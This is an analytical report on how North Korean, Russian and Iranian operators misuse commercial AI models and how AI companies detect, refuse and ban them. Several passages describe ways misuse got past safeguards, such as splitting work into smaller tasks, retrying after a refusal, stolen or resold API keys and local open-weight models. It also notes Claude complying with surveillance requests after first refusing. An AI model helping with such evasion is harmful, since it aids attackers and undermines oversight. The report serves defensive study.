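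How much AI adds also depends on the baseline. Suppose ChatGPT saves a phisher three hours a day, and a free, downloadable model would save two and a half. ChatGPT then saves three hours compared with using no AI, but only half an hour compared with using the free model. The three-hour figure matters for judging how dangerous AI is, and the half-hour figure for judging what OpenAI would achieve by closing the phisher's account.

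Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define these precisely, but speed is roughly how fast an operation goes, scale is how many targets or jobs one person can handle, and depth is how difficult a task that person can complete. An IT worker might use AI to finish a task faster, to hold three jobs at once, or to do a job he couldn't otherwise do.

AI may speed up one part of an operation without making the whole operation much faster. Suppose a cryptocurrency theft takes 30 days from the first message, and the hackers spend 25 of those days winning the target's trust. If AI halved the other five days of technical work, the theft would still take 27.5 days. But the hackers could use the time they saved to approach more people, which might increase the number of thefts.

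### Where the companies disagree

OpenAI made the most modest claim about how much AI helps. In October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks in under two years, it wrote that hackers and other abusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models.

 

In its October report, OpenAI described a Chinese-speaking group that used ChatGPT mainly to save time on phishing emails and code. OpenAI called the group competent but unsophisticated, and noticed that its polished emails still had implausible contact details in the signatures.

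OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-generated posts from one propaganda operation got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The success of a fake recruiter's message may likewise depend heavily on the profile behind it, although AI can help build the profile too.

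Google's position has changed more. In January 2025, Google reported that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume" without causing disruptive change (Lazzaro, 2025, *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet*). That November, it announced a "new operational phase" because hackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In February 2026 it again wrote about productivity gains, and by May it described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use.

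"Industrial-scale" is mainly a claim about how much AI is used. Google's May report also contains some evidence of more sophisticated use, by APT45 and by criminals who exploited a previously unknown flaw. But Google found no breakthrough in propaganda, where state-linked groups mostly used AI for research, writing and translation.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that AI can replace trained staff. It made this claim about North Korea's IT workers in August 2025, and also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. By September 2026 it had extended the claim to hacking in general, writing that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded states and individuals.

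Anthropic's best example is a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic believes this was one person, who tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. These results are impressive, but Anthropic doesn't show what the same people could have done without AI. The two students, for example, were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company.

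The companies' positions differ less than their wording. Anthropic accepts that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, which is close to OpenAI's position. A method can be public for years and still be too difficult for most people to use, so OpenAI could be right that its models revealed nothing new, and Anthropic could also be right that AI lets less skilled people use known methods.

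The two companies were also writing eleven months apart, about different users and models. Neither company is neutral, since OpenAI has a reason to play down its products' contribution to crime, and Anthropic's account of what criminals achieved with Claude also advertises how capable Claude is.

Anthropic's economic argument is more useful for thinking about North Korea. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible reward largely unchanged, so targets that weren't worth the effort become worthwhile. North Korea would pay for months of skilled work to steal billions of dollars, so cheaper labour probably wouldn't affect its decision to attack a large exchange. But it could easily affect whether a worker applies for one more job at $5,000 a month.

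### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also tried to measure how hackers use its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

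Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to work on malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Hackers might prefer to do that work themselves, or Claude might refuse to help with it more often. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model could help with the requested harm and how the user accessed the model. Coding agents and programming interfaces score higher than chat. The last 30 reflect the actual or potential consequences.

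Security analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who scores 30 for threat and 30 for vulnerability but has no known victim might get 60 instead of zero. This helps investigators notice dangerous users before they harm anyone. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

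The score doesn't directly measure uplift either, because a malicious expert gets points for intent and skill he would have had without Claude. He could outscore a beginner who gained far more from Claude.

The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious misuse, the banned accounts would look more dangerous even if hackers as a whole hadn't changed.

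A change in the share above a threshold can also look larger than the underlying change in scores. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both periods, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce this result. Most of the movement was from low risk to medium. Munera (2026) reports in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that an earlier version of the data covered 793 accounts over eleven months, and fewer than 1 percent of them were rated high or critical.

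The accounts' activities changed less than their risk ratings did. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These changes fit Anthropic's view that hackers are using AI later in their attacks, but they seem too small to explain most of the rise in risk ratings.

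The study's finding about skill bears most directly on whether AI can replace training. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, and would account for about 8 percent of the variation in the other scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least-skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled about 20.

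This is what we would expect if AI let beginners do experts' work, but there are other explanations. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation. For example, a beginner who pasted in somebody else's code might look like an expert. The study also has no comparison group from before AI, so skill may always have been a poor guide to how dangerous this kind of user was.

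When Guru and colleagues ranked the accounts without the skill grades, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the full ranking hardly changed. So errors in grading skill probably didn't determine which accounts looked most dangerous, though they could still have affected the correlation.

About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, yet there was no statistically significant difference between the risk scores of users who used only chat and those of users who used only coding agents. This is hard to interpret because the formula gives extra points for using coding agents. The chat users may have scored higher on something else, the extra points may be too few to matter, or the groups may be too small to show a difference.

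The selection of accounts limits all of these findings. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, which probably favours busy users over those who asked a few careful questions. They couldn't include people Anthropic didn't catch or people who used another company's model. They also anonymised the data and published no breakdown by state, so the study can't show whether North Korean users became more dangerous or how many of the 832 accounts were North Korean.

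Verizon used the earlier version of the data in its 2026 report on data breaches and reached a less alarming conclusion. It found that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that AI helped attackers automate and expand their use of techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved uncommon techniques, as TechTarget also reports. According to Munera, the median technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware.

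That is good evidence that most users were asking for help with familiar work, but a catalogue of known techniques is poorly suited to finding new ways of combining them. Guru and colleagues give the example of a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, but received the maximum score of 100 because the attackers had Claude carry out many stages of the operation by itself. The catalogue has no entry for that kind of autonomy.

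Verizon's conclusion may also already be out of date. The data end in early 2026, and several more capable models have come out since. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon warned its assessment might become obsolete as AI advanced.

### What would show uplift for North Korea?

Comparing what North Korean workers and hackers achieved before and after they started using AI would provide more direct evidence. Three useful measures are the number of jobs each worker holds, the time from first contact with a victim to a theft, and the number of workers North Korea deploys.

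Anthropic has not said how many jobs each worker holds. Verizon found that North Korean applicants had used around 15,000 stolen identities, according to Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's estimate of 1,450 to 3,200 workers would imply roughly five to ten identities each. But a worker may use many identities on failed applications, so this isn't the number of jobs per worker. A similar count from before 2022 would help show whether the workers had become more productive.

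The published times for thefts aren't comparable. The weeks that TRM Labs described for Drift and KelpDAO include preparation, while the 20 minutes at Binance cover only the final transfers. A useful comparison would need the dates of first contact and theft for many attacks before and after the hackers adopted AI. Even then, attacks could be faster because of AI, practice, or weaker security at the victims.

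Governments have published estimates of the number of workers, but the monitoring team and the earlier UN panel used different sources, so their counts don't show a reliable trend. AI could also raise or lower the number, because North Korea could use it to send out more people with less training or to earn the same amount with fewer people. Data on the workers' training, jobs and earnings would make the counts more informative.

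Income is an even less direct measure, because both of North Korea's revenue streams are older than these models. The workers' estimated income fell modestly between 2023 and 2024, while AI was spreading. AI may still have helped them, since employers were also becoming more suspicious and income might have fallen further without it. The sum stolen from Binance doesn't measure uplift either, because experts only suspect that the thieves used AI.

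## What did misuse detection catch, and what did it miss?

AI companies have stopped North Korean, Russian and Iranian users at very different stages. Anthropic banned some accounts before their users had entered a prompt, and found others only after the users had held jobs or stolen email. The timing depends largely on whether a user's requests look harmful in themselves or the company has to learn who the user is from another source.

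### The layers of detection

The model itself is the first safeguard. Developers train models such as Claude and Gemini to refuse clearly harmful requests, and a refusal takes effect immediately. Google says Gemini refused some requests from MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, when the group was researching custom malware in 2025. But after a refusal, the user keeps the account and can go on asking, and the model usually has no information about the user beyond the conversation.

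A classifier is a separate automated screen that scores requests or conversations for prohibited use. The company can use the score to block an answer or to decide which conversations its investigators should look at. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had stopped every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and traced the request to a platform that let dozens of biologists use AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

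Companies can use software to compare an account's sign-up details and network address with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that investigators have tied to a known actor. This doesn't require reading anything the user writes, and a match can stop the account before its first prompt. But a match is only possible if the user has reused something that has already been identified.

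Threat hunters search for misuse that automated checks have missed. Anthropic credits this kind of search with finding a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. In another case, its investigators used Clio, an automated tool that analyses Claude usage while protecting users' privacy, to find a Russian-speaking developer who was writing malware. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code, so even a ban the next morning would have been too late to keep the malware off the internet.

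Other investigations start with a tip from security firms, journalists or rival AI companies, who can see parts of an operation that the model's developer can't. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political propaganda operation in Kenya.

These layers run roughly from fastest to slowest. A refusal takes seconds, while a tip may arrive months after the misuse began. But a tip can reveal who the user is, which a refusal or a classifier usually can't.

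Companies say little about how the layers work together. Google says it uses classifiers and protections within the model for Gemini, and disables malicious accounts. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked how the company monitors use of Gemini, named measures such as removing suspicious links and asking users to confirm actions. Most of these protect ordinary users from malicious content that Gemini might read on their behalf, and they don't explain how Google finds a North Korean hacker's account.

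iTnews concludes that Google disables accounts after detecting misuse instead of blocking it in real time, which gives hackers a period in which to benefit. That is the outlet's own reading, and it is only partly right, since Gemini does refuse some requests immediately. But it describes the account bans well. The cryptocurrency thieves in UNC1069, for example, had already got some help from Gemini when Google disabled their account.

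### How the companies found each case

Fourteen cases involving North Korea, Russia or Iran show how much the point of discovery varies.

| Case | Company | How the company found it | How far the user had got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious Interview (North Korea) | Anthropic | Automated match with known traces | Four accounts open, no prompts | Two bans; the user abandoned the other two accounts |
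| Hacking accounts, February 2025 (possibly North Korea) | OpenAI | Tip from an industry partner | Phishing drafts and help with code | Bans; OpenAI passed on web addresses that hosted malware |
| IT workers (North Korea) | Anthropic | Public reporting, then private sharing | Most use came from people apparently in jobs | Bans; better matching of known traces |
| False job applicants, June 2025 (possibly North Korea) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Partly automated applications; number of jobs unknown | Bans; OpenAI informed other companies and authorities |
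| UNC1069 (North Korea) | Google | Undisclosed | Research, deceptive messages and attempts at theft software | Google disabled the account and strengthened Gemini's safeguards |
| MuddyWater (Iran) | Google | Undisclosed | Custom malware in development | Google disabled the group's assets and disrupted its wider campaign |
| GTG-20006, espionage (Russia) | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Theft of email from at least eight organisations | Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared intelligence |
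| GTG-27006, Moscow buyer (Russia) | Anthropic | Undisclosed | At least one order apparently on its way | Ban; monitoring for new accounts |
| GTG-30006, spyware (Iran) | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Development and testing of spyware | Bans; updated safeguards |
| GTG-34007, surveillance units (Iran) | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Surveillance tools already in use | Bans on 16 accounts; updated detection |
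| GTG-04001, radio propaganda (Russia) | Anthropic | Tip from outside researchers | Daily broadcasts in the Central African Republic | Ban; new automated detection |
| GTG-24015, state media (Russia) | Anthropic | Internal detection | Material already published and on air | Bans on four accounts; warnings to partners |
| GTG-34001, propaganda bodies (Iran) | Anthropic | Internal investigation | Posts on Iranian messaging services | Bans; warnings to partners |
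| GTG-27005, drone developers (Russia) | Anthropic | Internal investigation | Software tests on real hardware | Bans; updated safeguards |

In half of these cases, the company hasn't disclosed what first drew its attention to the accounts. The phrase "internal detection" could mean a classifier, a match with a known trace or an analyst's hunch. Companies have good reason to be vague, because a full explanation would show other operators what to avoid. But without those details, outsiders can't judge which safeguards work.

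In all three North Korean cases where the source of the first clue is public, it was outside the AI company. Other investigators had already reported the traces that exposed the Contagious Interview accounts. An industry partner tipped off OpenAI in the February 2025 case, and public reporting led Anthropic to the IT workers. By contrast, Anthropic says it found the Russian state-media accounts, the Iranian propagandists and the drone developers through its own work.

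One possible explanation is that propaganda and weapons software are easier to recognise from the requests alone. A request for code to steer an armed drone is alarming whoever sends it, unlike a request for a web page. But three North Korean cases are too few to establish this, and the companies chose which cases to publish.

The Contagious Interview case was the only one in which Anthropic acted before the user got any help from the model. Banning a user later doesn't undo what the model has already produced. The Iranian surveillance units had deployed a malicious browser extension before Anthropic closed their accounts. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped further design work but not the platform itself, which uses models on local machines.

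Late discovery does have one advantage, because people who use a model throughout an operation reveal a lot about that operation. OpenAI argues that AI probably made the false job applicants more efficient but also more exposed, since their requests showed how each stage of the scheme worked. MuddyWater made a more damaging mistake when it asked Gemini for help with a program that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. If Gemini had refused the first suspicious question, it might have prevented some harm, but Google would have learned less.

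### The Contagious Interview accounts

On 22 October 2024, someone working for Contagious Interview, the fake-job campaign against software developers, opened four accounts with Anthropic. The company's automated checks immediately banned two of them. Anthropic says the user then abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

The user had relied on network addresses and domains that appear in reports by Google and the security firm Silent Push. Anthropic could therefore reject the user because of where the accounts came from, without having to read any conversations or judge whether a request was malicious.

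Anthropic presents the case as evidence that proactive security works, and it clearly did for the two of four accounts that automated checks banned. The other two went unused because the user gave up, and a more persistent user might have started using them. Anthropic doesn't explain why the checks missed these accounts. They may have carried fewer known traces, or the checks may have needed more time.

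The accounts sent no prompts, so nobody outside the campaign knows what the user wanted from Claude. Judging from the campaign's earlier activity, Anthropic thinks the plan may have been to improve malware, write convincing messages to developers, or prepare fake coding tests.

The campaign continued without these accounts. By August 2025, its operators had produced new malware and adopted another way of tricking people into running it, and outside researchers had counted more than 140 victims worldwide. In 2026, The Hacker News reported 30,000 compromised devices, which suggests that the campaign later became much larger, though the two counts may measure different things.

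Anthropic claims only that the bans "potentially" prevented the hackers from using Claude to improve their campaign. That caution is appropriate, because the hackers could have switched to another company's model or an open-weight one, or used Claude accounts that Anthropic never connected to them. Losing Claude may have slowed their work or made their messages less convincing, but we can't tell from the number of victims, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the bans.

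The case also shows how much sign-up checks rely on earlier investigations. Google and Silent Push could report the campaign's infrastructure only because they had found it elsewhere, perhaps after an attack. If a group had used new addresses and domains, Anthropic's software would have had nothing to match them against.

### The IT workers' accounts

Anthropic discovered the IT workers much later in their operation. It first found accounts through recent public reporting on the scheme, then more through intelligence that other organisations had shared privately. By that time, most of the recorded use appeared to come from people who already had jobs, so automated checks had neither kept them out nor removed them early.

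Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were, how long the accounts had been open, or how much the workers had earned. If the delay in detection let 100 workers each keep a job for three extra months, they would bring in $3 million at the monitoring team's average of $10,000 a month. The number of workers and the length of the delay are assumptions, so the real sum could be far smaller or larger.

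These accounts were harder to find because most of the requests were harmless. Suppose a North Korean developer working under a false name asks Claude why a button on a web page has stopped working. Neither the question nor the answer is dangerous, and many honest developers ask the same thing. The request breaks Anthropic's rules only because of who is asking, which the question doesn't reveal.

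Better refusals wouldn't solve this problem. An IT worker for a sanctioned state asks Claude for the same help with web pages as ordinary customers do, so refusing the worker's requests would mean refusing theirs too. A classifier for malware or weapons wouldn't flag these requests, and neither would one that caught every harmful request, because asking to fix a button on a web page is harmless in itself.

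A request for malware can contain much of the evidence of misuse. An AI company can study more examples of malicious code and train its classifiers to recognise them. But to catch a North Korean IT worker, it needs evidence about the person, such as a network address that investigators have already tied to North Korea. It may also notice that one account writes résumés for several people and later replies to a manager as one of them.

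Account-level monitoring is meant to detect misuse from an account's conversations, sign-up data, network addresses and links to other accounts over time. Gathering enough evidence takes time, and the worker can earn wages in the meantime.

Anthropic says activity like the Moscow procurement manager's is also particularly hard to identify, because each request for a price, tender document or supplier seemed "individually mundane". But the manager's briefings on getting round trade controls made the intent clear. An IT worker has much less reason to explain the scheme to Claude, since the employer needs only a working web page.

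Some hackers' accounts also look ordinary at first, but Guru and colleagues found that using Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network was a useful warning sign. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832 accounts. No comparable sign is public for IT workers, who can do everything the scheme requires without breaking into anything.

After banning the IT workers' accounts, Anthropic improved its tools for collecting known indicators and comparing them with activity on its platform. This should help when a worker uses an address or domain that investigators have already reported, but it would help less against someone who used new equipment and made requests that looked like any other developer's.

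### What the refusals stopped

Refusals are most useful when users make their purpose obvious. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from GTG-30006, the Iranian group that built spyware to use against people in Iran. The safeguards were less consistent when the group split its work into smaller tasks.

Anthropic doesn't say how many openly malicious requests the group made, and the refusal rate leaves out requests that looked innocent. A high refusal rate can therefore accompany a great deal of help. Hypothetically, if the group made 1,000 requests and 50 were openly malicious, a refusal rate of 90 percent would mean that Claude refused 45 of those and answered five. If Claude also answered the other 950, it would have refused less than 5 percent of all the requests.

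Claude's refusals followed a similar pattern with GTG-34007, the two Iranian surveillance units. Anthropic says Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but that many of the requests for surveillance software got past its safeguards. This may be because it's rarely clear from a piece of software who will use it. A program that sorts social media posts, for example, could serve a market researcher or a security service.

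Anthropic also reports that Claude was inconsistent in refusing requests from surveillance operations linked to Chinese police and state security. In one case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. These cases show that the problem extends beyond requests that look harmless.

A refusal rate also gives every refusal equal weight. The Russian-speaking user behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants to draw the security forces' attention to them, and Claude refused. Such an accusation could lead to someone's arrest or death, so this refusal could matter more than dozens of refusals to write slanted news. The user then used claims from anonymous sources instead, and Anthropic doesn't say whether those claims named anyone.

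### The missing detection rate

Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate what share of sanctioned states' accounts the companies catch, and the companies may not know either. The calculation requires the total number of these accounts, including those the companies missed, but lists of bans only help count the ones they caught.

The number of accounts a company bans doesn't show what share of them it caught. If a company bans 100 North Korean accounts in a year, it could have caught about 91 percent of 110 accounts or 1 percent of 10,000, and its public report could look the same. If it bans 200 the next year, its detection might have improved, or there might have been more accounts to find. Some of the extra bans might also involve people who returned after earlier bans.

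In the Contagious Interview case, automated checks stopped two of four accounts. Anthropic could count the other two only because it connected them to the same user. An account it never linked to the campaign would be missing from both the total and the bans, so these figures don't establish a detection rate of 50 percent.

The study of 832 banned accounts has the same limitation. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find these accounts, but they don't say how many each found.

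Estimates of the IT workforce's size aren't enough to calculate how many Claude accounts the workers have, because nobody has published how many of them use Claude or how many accounts each user has. If Anthropic had banned 1,000 accounts, they might have belonged to 1,000 workers or to 200 workers with five accounts each.

A company could better estimate how many accounts it misses by comparing the accounts found in two different ways. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose automated checks find 60 North Korean accounts, outside tips lead to 40, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The automated checks found half of the accounts that the tips identified, so the company might guess that they find half of all North Korean accounts, which would make the total 120. The two methods together would have caught 80 of them, or about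 two-thirds.

This calculation works only if the two methods find accounts independently. A careless user who keeps the same network address is probably more likely both to fail an automated check and to appear in an outside tip. The two lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, and the company would underestimate how many accounts it had missed. Even so, outsiders would learn more from a flawed estimate with its assumptions explained than from the number of bans alone. The companies' threat reports don't contain the figures needed to make such an estimate.

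Companies could also test their safeguards by having staff or contractors pose as IT workers from sanctioned states, using realistic accounts and doing ordinary programming. The companies could then measure how many testers the safeguards found and how quickly. The results would depend on how well the testers imitated real workers, but the companies would know how many testers there were in total.

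Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it studied biological research. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of a fixed period is better evidence of how common something is than a selection of notable cases. But Anthropic could include only activity it had linked to those institutions, and such links are very hard to establish for IT workers.

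Independent evaluators might eventually free outsiders from relying on each company's own choice of examples. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies and assess their safety practices. Such evaluators could check how each detection method performed and ask to see misuse that the company had missed at first and discovered later. They still couldn't count accounts that nobody had found.

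Another useful figure would be the time between an account's first misuse and its ban. It would show how much help banned accounts received before the company caught them, though not how many accounts it missed. The published cases give only part of this information. The Russian drone developers, for example, opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the drone project in mid-May. Anthropic stopped it by August at the latest, so the project lasted at most about three and a half months. For most other cases, Anthropic doesn't give both dates.

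### What the companies have changed

The companies usually respond to a case by improving their defences against similar ones. After a criminal used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began developing a classifier for such activity. After finding someone who sold AI-generated ransomware, it introduced new ways to detect people uploading, changing or creating malware. Google says it used its findings about UNC1069 and MuddyWater to strengthen both its classifiers and Gemini itself, and it described the same approach again in February 2026.

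These changes probably help, but the companies haven't published before-and-after results showing how much. A classifier trained on past cases may work well against users who repeat the same methods but badly against those who try new ones.

By June 2026, Anthropic had moved some of its defences to the moment a user makes a request. Guru and colleagues report that safeguards on its most capable models now block requests for prohibited cyber activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Security professionals who need help with work that could serve either attackers or defenders can apply to a verification programme. Anthropic was also developing ways to recognise attacks that AI agents carry out over many steps.

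In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The hackers it describes used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This is encouraging, but misuse that Anthropic didn't detect would not appear in the report. People blocked by strict safeguards may also switch to weaker models instead of stopping. Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported country who was planning experiments with dangerous bird flu viruses. Its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so all the conversations took place on older or smaller ones. Anthropic thinks this greatly reduced how much Claude could help.

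The same approach would do little to limit an IT worker, because weaker models can also repair web pages. Identity checks are more relevant, since an IT worker's request is a violation because of who sends it. Anthropic can now require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of access from countries such as Russia and Iran, and it bans those who fail. However, North Korea has years of practice in using stolen identities and paying people to lend theirs.

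The most drastic change came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Ortutay reports that no specific security incident prompted that delay.

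The pause on releases suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider its current filters good enough for the models it could release next. The pause may keep more powerful hacking tools away from groups such as TraderTraitor for a time. But existing models remain available, and they were capable enough for the Russian spies, the Iranian surveillance units and the North Korean IT workers.

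## Can AI companies keep banned users out?

A ban closes an account, but the person who used it can usually try again. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave people in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic reports that the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic doesn't name the country, so the case shows only how quickly a determined user can return, not that a sanctioned state was involved.

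A ban disrupts a user's work more when the company finds the replacement account quickly. Suppose an IT worker needs three days to replace a banned Claude account. The worker is without Claude about 5 percent of the time if Anthropic takes 60 days to find each new account, and a third of the time if it takes six.

### How banned users return

The simplest way for a banned user to return is to open a new account with a new name, email address and payment method. People in unsupported countries can also hide their location, as the Moscow procurement manager and the Russian drone developers did.

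Some users keep spare accounts ready, so a ban may barely interrupt them. Anthropic says people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. North Korea's IT workers can't match Alibaba's resources, but they already manage many false identities and could each easily keep a spare account or two.

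Others switch to a different model. Anthropic watched employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, try to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and give up because its safeguards made the results worse. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, where they thought the safeguards were weaker. Many users wouldn't need to open a new account to switch. OpenAI found in early 2026 that a Chinese influence operator was already using more than one AI model.

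An IT worker with a job may not need a personal account, since many employers give their developers an AI coding assistant. The AI company would then see a paying customer's employee doing normal work, and under zero data retention the company would keep no record of that work. The published cases don't describe this, but some of the workers have very likely used an employer's account.

### Stolen and resold access

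A customer's software usually identifies itself to an AI company with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Anthropic describes criminal groups whose only aim is to steal these keys, or the data that keeps a user logged in. The groups often sell what they steal through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use each stolen key until its allowance runs out and replace it with another. Many of the keys come from customers who accidentally left them in public code or apps.

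A hacker with a stolen key can use the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the customer who owns the key. The French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took all of these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

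Banning works poorly against stolen keys. If Anthropic disables a stolen key, it interrupts the work of the customer who owns it, and the thief can switch to another key. The sign-up details also belong to the customer, so they don't identify the thief.

Resellers cause a similar problem for account-level monitoring. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If one of them had been a North Korean developer, that person's requests would have been mixed with the others'. Anthropic says it now tries to trace networks of such accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole network instead of one account at a time.

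Some people use Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude in July 2026. One of these customers was an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, who presumably thought a Chinese model was answering. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team had reported that a North Korean hacking group acquired DeepSeek accounts in 2025. If the group was still using them in July 2026, some of its requests might also have reached Claude, but no public evidence shows that they did.

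Anthropic doesn't connect North Korea to any of its examples of stolen or resold access. But the country's hackers are well placed to take part in this trade, because their Contagious Interview campaign infects the computers of software developers, who often have API keys.

Resold access also has risks for the buyer. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to companies that train AI models. A hacker who used such a service to plan a theft would leave a record of the plan with the reseller and any company that bought the conversations.

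### Models on the hackers' own machines

Hackers can avoid bans altogether by running an open-weight model themselves. In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, an espionage group known for phishing, had been setting up AI tools on a server it also used to control infected computers. Genians studied the server's logs for months and found three programs for running language models locally, speech-to-text software, and components for building AI agents.

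This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from the attackers' own server and doesn't depend on judging the style of a document. One program had created files that appear only after someone starts it, so the hackers had done more than download it. Another had created a database that lets a model search a user's own documents. Genians attributes the server to Kimsuky because the activity resembles the group's earlier campaigns and some of the Korean text has North Korean spellings.

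It's less clear what Kimsuky achieved with these tools. Genians judged that the group was at the research and learning stage. The server held Korean-language tutorials saved from blogs, and Genians found no sign that the hackers had trained their own model. Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*, however, reports that the group used local models to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks. The database shows that Kimsuky tried to connect documents to a model, but it doesn't show whether the documents were stolen or the answers were useful.

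Kimsuky hadn't given up commercial products either. The server had records of the coding assistant Cursor, and Asia Business Daily reports signs that the hackers used it to edit documents for their attacks. Genians also found components for calling OpenAI's models from other software. The group seems to have been trying whatever was available.

OpenAI banned accounts that behaved like Kimsuky's in February 2025, but only the timing suggests that bans pushed the group towards local models. Secrecy explains the move at least as well. The Irish Examiner's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* points out that local tools could let the hackers process documents without sending sensitive information to an outside company, which a spy agency would want even if no AI company had ever banned it.

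On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned more broadly that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency thinks these attacks have become cheaper largely because free hacking frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." It doesn't say how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers. This matters a lot for bans, because an AI company can find and close a reseller's accounts but can do nothing about a model that someone has already downloaded.

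Microsoft found two North Korean groups using ARTEX, the framework the NCSC sees most often, though the NCSC wasn't writing about North Korea in particular.

Open-weight models are still weaker at hacking than the best commercial ones. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best commercial models had succeeded in six and seven of ten. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. The test had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so real attacks would probably be harder.

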